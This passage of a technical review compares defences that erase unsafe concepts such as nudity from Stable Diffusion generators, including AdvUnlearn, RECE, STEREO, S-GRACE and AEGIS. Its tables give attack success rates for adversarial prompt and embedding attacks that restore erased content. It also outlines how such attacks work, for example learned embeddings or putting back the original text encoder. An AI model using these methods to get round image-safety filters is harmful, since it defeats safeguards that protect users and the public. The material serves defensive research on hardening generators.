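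| Church | 16% → 2% | 0% → 0% | 58% → 26% | 68% → 38% | 19.68 → 23.92 | 0.790 → 0.773 |
| Parachute | 6% → 2% | 4% → 0% | 48% → 24% | 60% → 38% | 19.72 → 26.42 | 0.787 → 0.757 |
| Golf ball | 4% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 16% → 10% | 16% → 6% | 20.64 → 25.38 | 0.774 → 0.748 |

R.A.C.E. lowered the success rate of every attack that had previously worked, including attacks not used in training. For nudity, the relative reduction was 64 percent on the original prompts, but only 41 percent on UnlearnDiffAtk and 35 percent on P4D, which could both adapt their prompts to the hardened model. Almost half of those adapted prompts still worked. For violence and illegal acts, R.A.C.E. gave very little protection against either search.

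Kim and colleagues suspect that "violence" and "illegal act" are poor names for what the prompts produce. They used CLIP to compare the unsafe images with each concept's name, and the similarity was 0.658 for nudity but only 0.533 and 0.526 for the other two. Their suspicion is plausible, because R.A.C.E. trains on the area around the name, and a picture of a bloody wound may correspond to vectors well outside that area. However, the comparison covers only three concepts.

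Kim and colleagues don't clearly report how often the training search still succeeds against the finished model. A table in their supplement gives success rates of 68 to 98 percent at the chosen settings. The rows are labelled with the names of the hardened models, but in the text they use the figures to choose how strong the training attack should be. If the figures do refer to the finished models, R.A.C.E. failed to protect them against the same attack used in training.

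The damage to harmless images was considerable. For nudity, FID rose by a third and CLIP score fell by 6 percent. Van Gogh's style was the exception, perhaps because its removal changed only the cross-attention layers. Kim and colleagues also used the models with an object erased to generate pictures of other ImageNet classes, then ran a classifier on the results. When the erased object was the parachute, the classifier was correct on 57 percent of these pictures with ESD and 41 percent with R.A.C.E. For golf balls, the figure fell from 45 to 35 percent. Erasing a region around a concept's name evidently also erases some neighbouring concepts.

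Two variants ran into the same trade-off. Penalizing changes to the weights improved FID only from 25.16 to 24.42, while UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate rose from 47 to 62 percent. Erasing three related words along with "nudity" lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate by only one point, to 46 percent, and P4D's from 49 to 42 percent, but worsened FID to 30.97.

### AdvUnlearn: two linked problems

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, presented AdvUnlearn. Several of them had also built UnlearnDiffAtk. They describe adversarial erasure as a game between an attacker and a defender, with one optimization problem inside another:

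Outer problem: choose weights θ that minimise L(θ, c*)

Inner problem: c* is the input c′ near c that minimises ‖Φ_new(z_t, c′) − Φ_old(z_t, c)‖²

The attacker solves the inner problem by finding c*, which makes the hardened system predict the same noise as the original system did for the forbidden concept, so the forbidden picture comes back. The defender then solves the outer problem by changing the weights so that c* stops working. This changes the inner problem, and the attacker has to search again. For AdvUnlearn, Φ_new includes both the text encoder and the denoising network, and θ can be the weights of either.

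Each round, the search starts with one random vector, placed where a word would go before the concept's name, and improves it over 30 steps. The defender then makes one update. Training to erase nudity takes 1,000 rounds at 78.57 seconds each on an A6000 graphics processor, or about 22 hours. A fast version with a single search step takes 12.13 seconds per round, or under three and a half hours in total, but UnlearnDiffAtk then succeeds 28.9 percent of the time instead of 21.1.

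#### Protecting harmless prompts

Zhang and colleagues first tried to harden the denoising network by adding only adversarial training to ESD. This lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 73 to 43 percent but worsened image quality, raising FID from 18.18 to 26.48. R.A.C.E., which also hardened the denoising network, had reached similar figures of 47 percent and 25.16, although the two groups measured FID on different numbers of images.

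To limit the damage, AdvUnlearn adds a term to the defender's loss:

L(θ, c*) = L_ESD(θ, c*) + γ · average of ‖Φ_new(z_t, h) − Φ_old(z_t, h)‖²

L_ESD is the ESD loss with c* in place of c, and h is a harmless prompt. The added term grows when the new system's prediction for h differs from the original's. Zhang and colleagues used 243 prompts of the form "a photo of [everyday object]" and drew five for each update.

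AdvUnlearn uses a language model to filter its supposedly harmless training prompts, removing any that might lead to nudity without mentioning it. Without this filter, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 38.0 percent of the time instead of 21.1, presumably because training on a few of those prompts preserved the system's ability to generate nudity.

The weight γ sets the balance between resistance to attack and CLIP score. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300, but also increased the share of prompts with which UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded from 13.2 to 36.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.3 for erasing nudity.

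#### Training the text encoder

Adding the term preserved the denoising network's image quality but removed most of the protection. AdvUnlearn became effective when Zhang and colleagues trained the text encoder instead. The table shows results for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, tested with the UnlearnDiffAtk attack.

| Method | Part in training | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
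| No defence | none | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoising network | 73.2% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | Denoising network | 43.5% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoising network | 64.8% | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.34 |

The encoder is a natural place for a defence because every written prompt passes through it. A defence in the denoising network has to handle each set of vectors that could produce the concept, while a retrained encoder can stop producing those vectors. The encoder also has fewer weights than the denoising network, so training converges faster.

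But the table doesn't fully show what adversarial training contributes. An encoder trained with plain ESD was even harder to attack, with an attack success rate of 3.5 percent, though its FID of 59.10 shows that it badly degraded ordinary pictures. The table doesn't include an encoder trained with ESD and the harmless prompts but no adversarial search, so we can't tell how much of the 21.1 percent result comes from the search and how much from the choice of encoder.

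Indirect evidence suggests that the search matters. Thirty search steps gave better protection than one. The form of the search mattered too, because two other ways of altering the concept's name during training left attack success rates of 36.6 and 45.1 percent.

The number of encoder layers that need training depends on the concept. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) recommends editing only the early layers, which saves time and memory. Zhang and colleagues found that training the first layer alone was enough for objects and styles. For nudity, training the first few layers wasn't enough to protect against adversarial prompts, and protection kept improving as they trained more.

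### AdvUnlearn against other searches

The nudity tests used I2P prompts. The success rates are consistent with a set of 142 prompts, so 21.1 percent would be 30 prompts. For each object, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 50 prompts. PH2P, like the related method PEZ, recovers a prompt from an image. The first column of figures gives the ESD result followed by the AdvUnlearn result, and the other columns give only AdvUnlearn results. Before erasure, FID was 16.70 and the CLIP score was 0.311.

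| Concept | UnlearnDiffAtk, ESD → AdvUnlearn | CCE | PEZ | PH2P | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73.2% → 21.1% | 39.4% | 3.5% | 5.6% | 19.34 | 0.290 |
| Van Gogh | 36% → 2% | 28% | 0% | 0% | 16.96 | 0.308 |
| Church | 60% → 6% | 36% | 2% | 4% | 18.06 | 0.305 |
| Parachute | 58% → 14% | 48% | 0% | 0% | 17.78 | 0.306 |
| Tench (a fish) | 48% → 4% | 24% | 0% | 2% | 17.26 | 0.307 |
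| Garbage truck | 26% → 8% | 44% | 4% | 6% | 17.92 | 0.305 |

Zhang and colleagues don't give a success rate for the training search itself. The closest substitute is P4D, which optimises the same quantity. It succeeded with 19.7 percent of the nudity prompts against AdvUnlearn, compared with 71.3 percent against ESD. The paper treats UnlearnDiffAtk as an unseen attack because it optimises something else. But it still resembles the training search, since it adds tokens in front of a prompt and AdvUnlearn trains against a vector in front of the concept's name. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk also had almost identical success rates on all six erased models in the comparison, so doing well against both is hardly stronger evidence than doing well against one.

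The low PEZ and PH2P scores are not very informative, because PEZ had succeeded only 8 percent of the time against an ESD nudity model in R.A.C.E.'s tests. The CCE results are more informative. CCE, which learns its embedding from pictures of the concept, beat UnlearnDiffAtk on every concept in the table. For garbage trucks, it succeeded 44 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for UnlearnDiffAtk.

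Erasing nudity also reduced image quality the most. The CLIP score fell by about 7 percent from the original model, compared with 1 to 2 percent for the other concepts. Still, AdvUnlearn balanced robustness and image quality much better than competing methods. SalUn, an erasure method without adversarial training, limited UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate to 11.3 percent, but its FID was 33.62. ScissorHands and EraseDiff lowered the success rate to 7.0 and 2.1 percent, but their FID scores were 128.53 and 233.31, and they produced similar images whatever the prompt.

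#### The 2026 re-test

Xiang and colleagues tested several concept-erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used a vision-language model to detect nudity instead of NudeNet, the detector in both 2024 papers, because NudeNet often flagged censored or non-explicit images as nude. The table shows the share of attempts to generate nudity that succeeded.

| Attack | No defence | ESD | AdvUnlearn |
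|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 35.6% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| PEZ | 31.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 34.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 70.5% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| P4D | 40.7% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 39.8% | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| CCE | 3.5% | 46.5% | 49.3% |
| TINA+ | 42.4% | 39.0% | 44.9% |

In the re-test, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded only 39.8 percent of the time against an undefended model, compared with 100 percent in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Many of the successes counted in 2024 may have been pictures that most people wouldn't call nude, though differences in the prompts or search settings could also have contributed. The rates from the two papers can't be compared directly, but AdvUnlearn did better than ESD against text attacks under both judges. In the re-test, this included MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, which Zhang and colleagues hadn't tried on AdvUnlearn.

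CCE, by contrast, succeeded slightly more often on AdvUnlearn than on ESD. Its 3.5 percent success rate on the undefended model is strange because that model readily generates nudity, so CCE's results must depend on more than the defence. STEREO, a later method that repeats the search for embeddings, reduced CCE's success rate to 0.7 percent.

The TINA+ result is easier to explain, because the encoder version of AdvUnlearn leaves the denoising network unchanged, so a probe that uses no text should still find the erased concepts. This matters little for a website that accepts only typed prompts, but it is a serious weakness for published weights, because anyone who has them could also put the original CLIP encoder back.

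Xiang and colleagues also confirmed that AdvUnlearn worsens image quality and the match between images and prompts. FID rose from 14.0 to 15.4, and the CLIP score fell from 26.6 to 24.1 on their scale, the second-lowest CLIP score of the nine erased models they compared for nudity.

### Reusing the encoder in other generators

Other generators also rely on CLIP, so a hardened encoder can replace theirs. Zhang and colleagues hardened an encoder on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it in three other systems without further training.

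In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success on nudity from 95.7 to 16.2 percent, a better result than on the model where it was trained. The benefit was much smaller in two customised generators, where success fell from 83.1 to 43.0 percent (Protogen) and from 90.1 to 61.3 percent (DreamShaper). FID worsened by about four points in each, compared with 2.4 points in version 1.5.

This pattern makes sense because training rewarded the encoder for producing vectors that version 1.4's denoising network turns into harmless pictures. Version 1.5 has a closely related network and processes the vectors in much the same way. The customised networks may produce different pictures from them, including nudity. A hardened encoder is therefore an easy starting point for a new generator, but the developer would have to test the combination and probably train it further.

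### From altered embeddings to whole sentences

R.A.C.E. trains on small changes to the vectors of a concept's name, and AdvUnlearn trains on a learned vector placed in front of that name. These inputs don't have to correspond to anything a person could type. A company's red-team prompts, which neither method trains on, are usually whole sentences, often without the concept's name, and their vectors can lie far from the region either method searches.

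Searching near the name produces a new failure in the current model at every update, whereas stored prompts become less useful as the model learns to handle them. Some of the protection also carries over to sentences. On I2P prompts, which people wrote, R.A.C.E. reduced the rate of nude images from 14 to 5 percent without having trained on them.

However, the people who wrote those sentences were not trying to defeat R.A.C.E. Protection is weaker against sentences found by a search that targets the hardened model. *AutoPrompt* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached 30.5 percent success on AdvUnlearn's nudity model with readable prompts, compared with 9.5 percent for P4D and 3.0 percent for UnlearnDiffAtk under the same word filter. An encoder that resists odd tokens in front of a prompt can therefore still be vulnerable to ordinary language.

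A developer could add red-team sentences to the outer step, alongside the input from the inner search. The ESD loss accepts the vectors of any text, so this would need no new mathematics. The developer would have to choose harmless prompts more carefully, though, because erasing a whole long sentence could also impair the generator's ability to draw the ordinary people, places and objects that the sentence mentions.

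## STEREO, RECE, S-GRACE and AEGIS: covering more routes back to an erased concept

In the 2026 re-test, AdvUnlearn stopped nearly every attack made of real tokens, but not CCE's learned embeddings. Adversarial training can only repair the failures that its search finds, so several groups have tried to improve the search. RECE replaces the search with a formula, STEREO repeats it and saves the results, and S-GRACE does it with much less computation. AEGIS adds a second search to choose what the model should move away from.

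Even the newest of these papers ran most of its tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the percentages below describe an old generator.

### Existing tokens and new embeddings

A text encoder stores one embedding for each token in its fixed vocabulary. UnlearnDiffAtk can only combine these embeddings. CCE uses a technique called textual inversion, which adds a made-up word and adjusts its embedding until the model draws the erased concept. The resulting embedding can lie anywhere between the stored ones and usually doesn't match any word a person could type.

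Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025) argue in *SuMa* that this wider search space explains why R.A.C.E. and AdvUnlearn resist UnlearnDiffAtk but not CCE. When they used AdvUnlearn to erase three characters (Grumpy Cat, Mickey Mouse and R2-D2) from Stable Diffusion 1.4, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 3 percent of the time, while CCE succeeded 95 percent of the time, almost as often as on the original model.

The explanation needs a small correction, because R.A.C.E. and AdvUnlearn also train on vectors that match no real word. They are limited because they stay close to the concept's name, which CCE can leave out.

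Nguyen and colleagues also measured how similar the embeddings that produce a concept are to one another. They ran textual inversion on the original model and saved embeddings from the later part of the run, all of which produced the concept. When they erased one at random with CA, an older erasure method, the others stopped working too. Their cosine similarity to the erased embedding (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.6 and 1. Running textual inversion again on the erased model then produced another embedding that restored the concept, with a similarity of only 0.3 to 0.4 to the earlier ones. Erasing an embedding seems to disable similar ones too, but the concept can still be produced by embeddings that are less similar.

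### RECE: calculating the way back

Gong, Chen and colleagues proposed RECE in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024). RECE directly calculates an embedding that restores the erased concept, instead of refining one step by step.

RECE edits only the matrices that multiply the text vectors in the cross-attention layers. It starts with UCE, an earlier method that replaces each matrix W_old with W_new. The new matrices give the word "nudity" the effect that an empty prompt used to have, and change the effects of other words as little as possible. After this edit, "nudity" produced landscapes and other unrelated images.

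But other embeddings could still produce nudity. To find one, RECE minimises

Σ ‖W_new c′ − W_old c‖² + λ‖c′‖²

where c is the embedding of "nudity", c′ is the embedding to be found, and the sum runs over the edited matrices. The first part is small when c′ affects the edited model as c affected the original. The expression is quadratic in c′, so it has one minimum, and a formula gives it exactly:

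c′ = (λI + Σ W_newᵀ W_new)⁻¹ (Σ W_newᵀ W_old) c

As a simple example, suppose the matrices are single numbers. W_old is 2, c is 1, and the edit has reduced W_new to 0.5. The original output was 2. With λ at 0, the formula gives c′ = 4, and 0.5 × 4 restores the full output. With λ at 0.25, it gives c′ = 2, which restores half.

RECE then erases c′ as it erased the original word, and calculates a new c′ for the changed model. The λ term limits side effects by keeping c′ small, since erasing a vector of zeros would change nothing. When c′ was erased without this limit, the model drew unrelated subjects poorly. Gong and colleagues ran three rounds for nudity, which took about three seconds in total.

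In images generated from 4,703 I2P prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts with the original model, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. Feet, bellies and armpits made up 48 of the 66. RECE's FID of 2.82 isn't comparable with the FIDs of 15 to 20 in other papers, because Gong and colleagues compared its images with the original model's images rather than with photographs.

RECE did much worse against attacks that search for prompts using the hardened model itself. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives attack success rates for nudity, copied from the original papers. Ring-A-Bell, which doesn't search against the hardened model, succeeded against RECE 13.4 percent of the time, while P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, which do, succeeded 64.8 and 65.5 percent of the time. Yin and colleagues ran their own tests for Van Gogh's style,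 and RECE did worse than plain ESD. P4D succeeded 64 percent of the time against RECE and 26 percent against ESD.

RECE's formula is exact, but it solves a narrow problem. It finds one embedding per round, for a total of three for nudity and one for a style, using only the output of the edited matrices. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk can place several tokens in front of a prompt and score them by the whole network's prediction, so they can probably use routes that RECE doesn't calculate.

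### STEREO: collecting embeddings before erasing them

*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) searches for embeddings in one stage and does the final erasure in another. In the first stage, it erases the concept, uses textual inversion to find an embedding that brings it back, erases that embedding too, and repeats, saving every embedding it finds. In the second, it returns to the original model and erases all the saved embeddings in a single round of fine-tuning. The training objective includes an "anchor concept", which is meant to limit the damage to other pictures. Because this stage starts again from the original model, the final model doesn't carry the accumulated side effects of the first stage.

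Nguyen and colleagues tested how many embeddings this requires by applying STEREO's second stage to embeddings they had collected themselves. CCE still succeeded 85.3 percent of the time when they erased two embeddings, but only 3.2 percent when they erased three. Once three were saved, later embeddings had an average similarity above 0.6 to the space the saved ones spanned. Erasing one embedding had also disabled others at that level of similarity. These results come from experiments on five concepts, and a concept as broad as nudity may need more than three embeddings.

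#### Results by attack

Yin and colleagues and Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, both tested STEREO on nudity while proposing methods that compete with it. The *AEGIS* group is different from the one behind DREAM. The table gives attack success rates, with AdvUnlearn for comparison.

| Attack | AdvUnlearn, tested by Yin and colleagues | STEREO, tested by Yin and colleagues | STEREO, tested by Li and colleagues |
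|---|---|---|---|
| CCE | 57.8% | 5.6% | not reported |
| P4D | 19.7% | 29.6% | 45.8% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 21.1% | 31.0% | 14.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 16.9% | 7.8% | 7.0% |

STEREO stops CCE, as it also did in the 2026 re-test. Nguyen and colleagues measured CCE success rates between 0 and 5 percent on objects, celebrities, characters and an artistic style. CCE works by textual inversion, which is also how STEREO finds its training examples, so these low rates show how well STEREO resists the kind of search it was trained on. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk are less like that search, and in Yin and colleagues' tests both succeeded more often against STEREO than against AdvUnlearn.

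This conflicts with a conclusion in *SuMa*. Nguyen and colleagues found that UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded only 1.5 percent of the time after they had erased three embeddings, and inferred that textual inversion also covers what UnlearnDiffAtk finds. That inference evidently doesn't hold for nudity. Textual inversion searches a space that contains the embedding of every existing token, but each run returns only one point, so training on a few of these points can leave gaps that even a search with fewer options can find.

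#### What STEREO does to image quality

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Nguyen and colleagues measured an FID of 26.3 to 28.0 for STEREO, compared with 18.0 to 19.3 for CA and 16.6 to 17.2 for MACE, neither of which uses adversarial training. STEREO's FID was therefore about 1.4 to 1.7 times as high, a smaller gap than their statement that it is "nearly double" that of ordinary erasure methods.

They also had to re-implement STEREO for this test, and other sources give much lower figures. Yin and colleagues mark the values in their table that they measured themselves. STEREO's FID values are unmarked, so by their convention they come from the STEREO paper. Van Gogh's style is the only concept for which all three comparisons include STEREO.

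| Concept erased | Source of STEREO's FID | Original model | STEREO | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | Nguyen and colleagues | 17.04 | 28.04 | 65% |
| Van Gogh | Li and colleagues | 16.70 | 20.42 | 22% |
| Van Gogh | STEREO paper, listed by Yin and colleagues | 14.05 | 16.19 | 15% |
| Nudity | Li and colleagues | 16.70 | 18.27 | 9% |
| Nudity | STEREO paper, listed by Yin and colleagues | 14.05 | 15.70 | 12% |

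All of these figures show some damage, but none supports "nearly double". Nguyen and colleagues used only 5,000 images, which tends to raise FID, but that would have raised the original model's score too. Their version of STEREO probably erased more aggressively than the original version did.

Their own method, SuMa, reduces the damage by replacing the concept with a similar but more general one. Early in a textual-inversion run for Grumpy Cat, for example, the embedding still produces an ordinary cat. SuMa maps the embeddings that produce the concept onto these early ones. For Van Gogh's style, this held CCE's success rate to 5 percent with an FID of 17.18. But using embeddings from step 70 of the run instead of step 50 raised CCE's success rate on the three characters from 17 to 83 percent, because the later embeddings were too close to the characters. Nguyen and colleagues designed SuMa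 for such narrow concepts and acknowledge that it works less well on sexual content.

### S-GRACE: a search with one sample

Yin and colleagues propose S-GRACE to reduce the computing time that adversarial training takes. Evaluating an embedding accurately would require averaging the network's prediction errors over many noise samples at different denoising steps, but each sample adds computing time. According to Yin and colleagues, AdvUnlearn draws one new sample for each step of its search, while R.A.C.E. uses the same sample throughout.

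They measured this trade-off on models from which ESD had only partly erased a concept. For each search, they generated 100 images and compared them with a description of the concept. For nudity, the CLIP score was 26.16 when the search used 100 samples, 23.35 with ten and 22.64 with one. Searches with fewer samples found embeddings that depicted the concept less well, so training on them would leave more of the concept in the model.

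S-GRACE keeps the single sample but adds guidance from the text encoder. Its search minimises

‖n − Φ(z_t, c_adv)‖² + λ[1 − sim(T(c), T(c_adv))]

Here c_adv is the embedding being adjusted, T is the original text encoder, and sim is cosine similarity. The added term penalises an embedding whose encoded meaning drifts from the concept's name. This raised the CLIP score for nudity to 23.42, about level with ten samples but far below 100.

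CLIP score favors the guided search, which now rewards similarity inside a CLIP encoder, so the effect on the hardened model is better evidence. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 73.9 percent of the time against the model hardened without the guidance, compared with 12.7 percent with it. When the guidance was five times as strong, the rate rose to 37.3 percent.

#### Moving the concept to a harmless neighbour

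The erasure step trains only the text encoder. Let T_new be the encoder in training and a an anchor, a word whose meaning should stay the same. S-GRACE minimises the average of

1 + sim(T(c), T_new(c_adv)) + α[1 − sim(T(c_adv), T_new(c_adv))] + β‖T(a) − T_new(a)‖²

The first similarity term pushes the output for c_adv away from the forbidden concept, while the α term pulls it back towards its original position. Together, they should move the output to something similar but harmless, without anyone having to choose a substitute. The β term keeps the outputs for the anchors fixed. The anchors are keywords that GPT-4 lists as often appearing with the concept but unrelated to it.

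Both of the last two terms are needed to preserve image quality. When Yin and colleagues removed either one, UnlearnDiffAtk never succeeded, but FID rose to about 90 and the model could no longer produce coherent pictures. The choice of anchors also affects safety. When they used Llama-3-8B, a smaller language model, instead of GPT-4 to choose the anchors, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate nearly doubled, from 12.7 to 23.9 percent.

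The erasure step is fast because it doesn't involve the denoising network. S-GRACE runs four rounds with eight embeddings each and takes about four minutes. In the same comparison, STEREO took 40 minutes and AdvUnlearn took 1,170.

#### What S-GRACE stops

On nudity, S-GRACE reduced P4D's success rate to 14.8 percent, UnlearnDiffAtk's to 12.7 percent and Ring-A-Bell's to 5.6 percent. But it lowered the CLIP score from 31.34 to 29.44, whereas STEREO kept it at 30.23 and RECE at 30.95, so Yin and colleagues' claim of superior utility doesn't hold for nudity.

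Violence and illegal activity were much harder to erase. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 37.6 percent of the time on violence and 73.5 percent on illegal activity. In all four rounds of training, the embeddings that S-GRACE found for these two concepts often didn't depict them. As with R.A.C.E., the concepts' names may be part of the problem, since S-GRACE's guidance relies on them and could easily misdirect the search.

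Yin and colleagues report that S-GRACE remains vulnerable to CCE, which succeeded 59.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.8 percent against AdvUnlearn and 71.1 percent against R.A.C.E. They attribute CCE's success to its use of many more samples, which lets it learn embeddings that capture the concept better than a single-sample search can. They add that STEREO resists CCE but requires significant computation to do so, though their table lists 40 minutes for STEREO, the same as for plain ESD.

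The hardened encoder also works in other generators without further training. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against it was 22.7 percent in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 23.2 in Protogen and 44.0 in DreamShaper. AdvUnlearn's encoder resisted the attack better in version 1.5 but much worse in the two customised generators. Yin and colleagues also trained one of the two text encoders in the larger SDXL, but tested it for nudity only with ordinary I2P prompts. The share that produced nudity fell from 11.3 to 5.4 percent, which doesn't measure how the model would handle an adaptive search.

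### AEGIS: choosing what to push away from

Li and colleagues tested how much erasing one word affects related words. After they erased "nudity" with ESD, the model's predictions for "naked" also changed considerably, but those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" changed much less. An attack could then approach the concept through those last three words.

AEGIS addresses this by learning the point that the model should move away from. It adjusts an embedding c′ to minimise

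‖Φ_old(z_t, c′) − Φ_new(z_t, c)‖² + ‖Φ_old(z_t, c′) − Φ_old(z_t, c)‖²

This brings the original network's prediction for c′ close to what both the original and the partly erased network predict for the concept's name. Li and colleagues hypothesise that c′ ends up near the centre of the concept's meaning, so that moving away from it also affects synonyms.

The erasure loss is ESD's with two substitutions:

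‖Φ_new(z_t, c*) − [Φ_old(z_t) − η(Φ_old(z_t, c′) − Φ_old(z_t))]‖²

AEGIS finds the input c* with a search like AdvUnlearn's. In the target, it replaces the concept's name with a learned embedding, c′. To save time, it takes only one step in each search before updating the weights.

The learned target made a large difference even on its own. Adding it to ESD reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 76.1 to 26.1 percent. Adding it to the version of AdvUnlearn that trains the denoising network reduced the attack's success rate from 64.8 to 5.6 percent. These results are good evidence that the target matters, whether or not c′ lies at the centre of the concept.

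#### Projecting the gradients

AdvUnlearn's list of harmless prompts can miss subjects that need protection. AEGIS uses no such list and instead tries to keep the weights θ close to their original values θ₀, on the assumption that a small change will do little damage.

At each update, the erasure loss has a gradient g_e, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The vector g_r = θ − θ₀ records how far the weights have already moved. If following g_e would take them further from the start, AEGIS uses the corrected gradient

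g_e − ω (g_e · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

If the update would bring the weights closer to the start or leave the distance unchanged, no correction is needed.

Suppose a model has two weights and g_r is (1, 0), meaning the first weight has increased. If g_e is (−0.6, 0.8), an ordinary update would increase the first weight further. With ω at 1, the corrected gradient is (0, 0.8), so the update changes only the second weight and the erasure continues without adding to the existing drift. AEGIS starts with ω at 0 so that the correction doesn't hold back the erasure early on, and increases ω as the two aims begin to conflict.

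Without this adjustment, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity rose from 8.5 to 26.2 percent and FID worsened from 17.43 to 19.84. Li and colleagues also tried training on harmless objects from COCO instead of penalising distance from the original weights, and the results were only slightly worse (9.9 percent attack success and an FID of 18.15).

#### Results by attack and generator

| Concept and generator | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID, original → AEGIS |
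|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 12.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 16.70 → 17.43 |
| Van Gogh, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 36% | 12% | 10% | 16.70 → 17.25 |
| Church, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 28% | 6% | 8% | 16.70 → 19.06 |
| Nudity, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 35.9% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 16.15 → 17.08 |
| Van Gogh, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 40% | 28% | 22% | 16.15 → 16.68 |
| Church, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 34% | 16% | 24% | 16.15 → 16.69 |

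For nudity, all three attacks succeeded about three times as often on Stable Diffusion 2.1 as on 1.4. Li and colleagues attribute this to the newer model's different text encoder and training data, which may have left its concepts more entangled. A good result on version 1.4 therefore doesn't reliably predict a good result on even the next generation of the same product.

The comparison with AdvUnlearn also overstates AEGIS's advantage. Li and colleagues applied every competing method to the denoising network, where AEGIS works, and that version of AdvUnlearn let through 80.1 percent of P4D's nudity prompts and 64.8 percent of UnlearnDiffAtk's. The text-encoder version let through about 20 percent of each attack's prompts, so AEGIS's lead over it is much smaller. Li and colleagues also list the attack success rate of the denoising-network version next to an FID of 19.34, which Zhang and colleagues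 reported for the text-encoder version.

### Comparing the four

The table covers nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last two columns show how much FID rose and CLIP score fell relative to the original model, as measured in the same paper.

| Method and source of results | What the training search can find | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | CCE | FID rise | CLIP score fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
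| RECE, Yin and colleagues | One calculated embedding per round | 64.8% | 65.5% | 13.4% | not reported | 3% | 1% |
| RECE, Li and colleagues | As above | 87.3% | 72.5% | 13.4% | not reported | 5% | 5% |
| STEREO, Yin and colleagues | New embeddings learned from pictures | 29.6% | 31.0% | 7.8% | 5.6% | 12% | 4% |
| STEREO, Li and colleagues | As above | 45.8% | 14.1% | 7.0% | not reported | 9% | 8% |
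| S-GRACE, Yin and colleagues | Embeddings kept close in meaning to the name | 14.8% | 12.7% | 5.6% | 59.9% | 7% | 6% |
| AEGIS, Li and colleagues | Embeddings near the name, plus a learned target | 12.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% | not reported | 4% | 3% |

AEGIS appears to beat S-GRACE by two to four percentage points on each shared attack, but the two groups' results for STEREO differ by about 16 points on both P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, in opposite directions. They disagree even more on Van Gogh's style. Yin and colleagues found that no attack succeeded against STEREO, while Li and colleagues reported success rates of 48 percent for P4D and 30 percent for UnlearnDiffAtk. Gaps of a few points between papers therefore can't establish which method is better.

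The criteria for judging images may explain part of this. Yin and colleagues counted an image as nude if a detector found any body part with a score above 0.45. By that standard, 92 percent of the ordinary test prompts already produced nude images on the original model.

The lack of CCE results for AEGIS matters more than the small differences. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against S-GRACE 12.7 percent of the time, but CCE succeeded 59.9 percent of the time, so AEGIS's low attack success rates under token searches don't show how well it would resist a learned embedding. Its adversarial inputs stay near the concept's name, as AdvUnlearn's do, which is a reason to expect weak resistance. Its learned target might compensate for that, but testing this would require a new CCE search against the finished model.

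## AlignGuard: preference training on synthetic unsafe prompts

R.A.C.E. and S-GRACE both start from a concept's name, which may be why they did badly on violence and illegal acts. Preference training starts from examples instead. The developer fine-tunes the generator on pairs of images to favour the better one in each pair. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to safety. A language model writes the unsafe prompts and the generator produces the images, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

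The AlignGuard team includes all six people who built Latent Guard. They first called the method SafetyDPO and presented it at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. They used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, which are all old generators. In 2026, other researchers tested the method and found weaker protection than the paper reported.

### From a list of harms to pairs of pictures

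AlignGuard's training dataset, CoProV2, covers the same 723 concepts as Latent Guard's dataset, CoPro. The concepts fall into seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. Liu and colleagues wrote new prompts because few of CoPro's unsafe prompts had produced unsafe pictures.

As with CoPro, a language model wrote unsafe captions that contained each concept's exact word, and each caption got a harmless rewrite. The unsafe captions now came from Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, which was instructed to choose the offensive meaning of any ambiguous word. The generator that Liu and colleagues wanted to protect then generated an image from each version, so each example has an unsafe prompt, a safe prompt and an image for each. CoProV2 contains 23,690 such examples, 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing.

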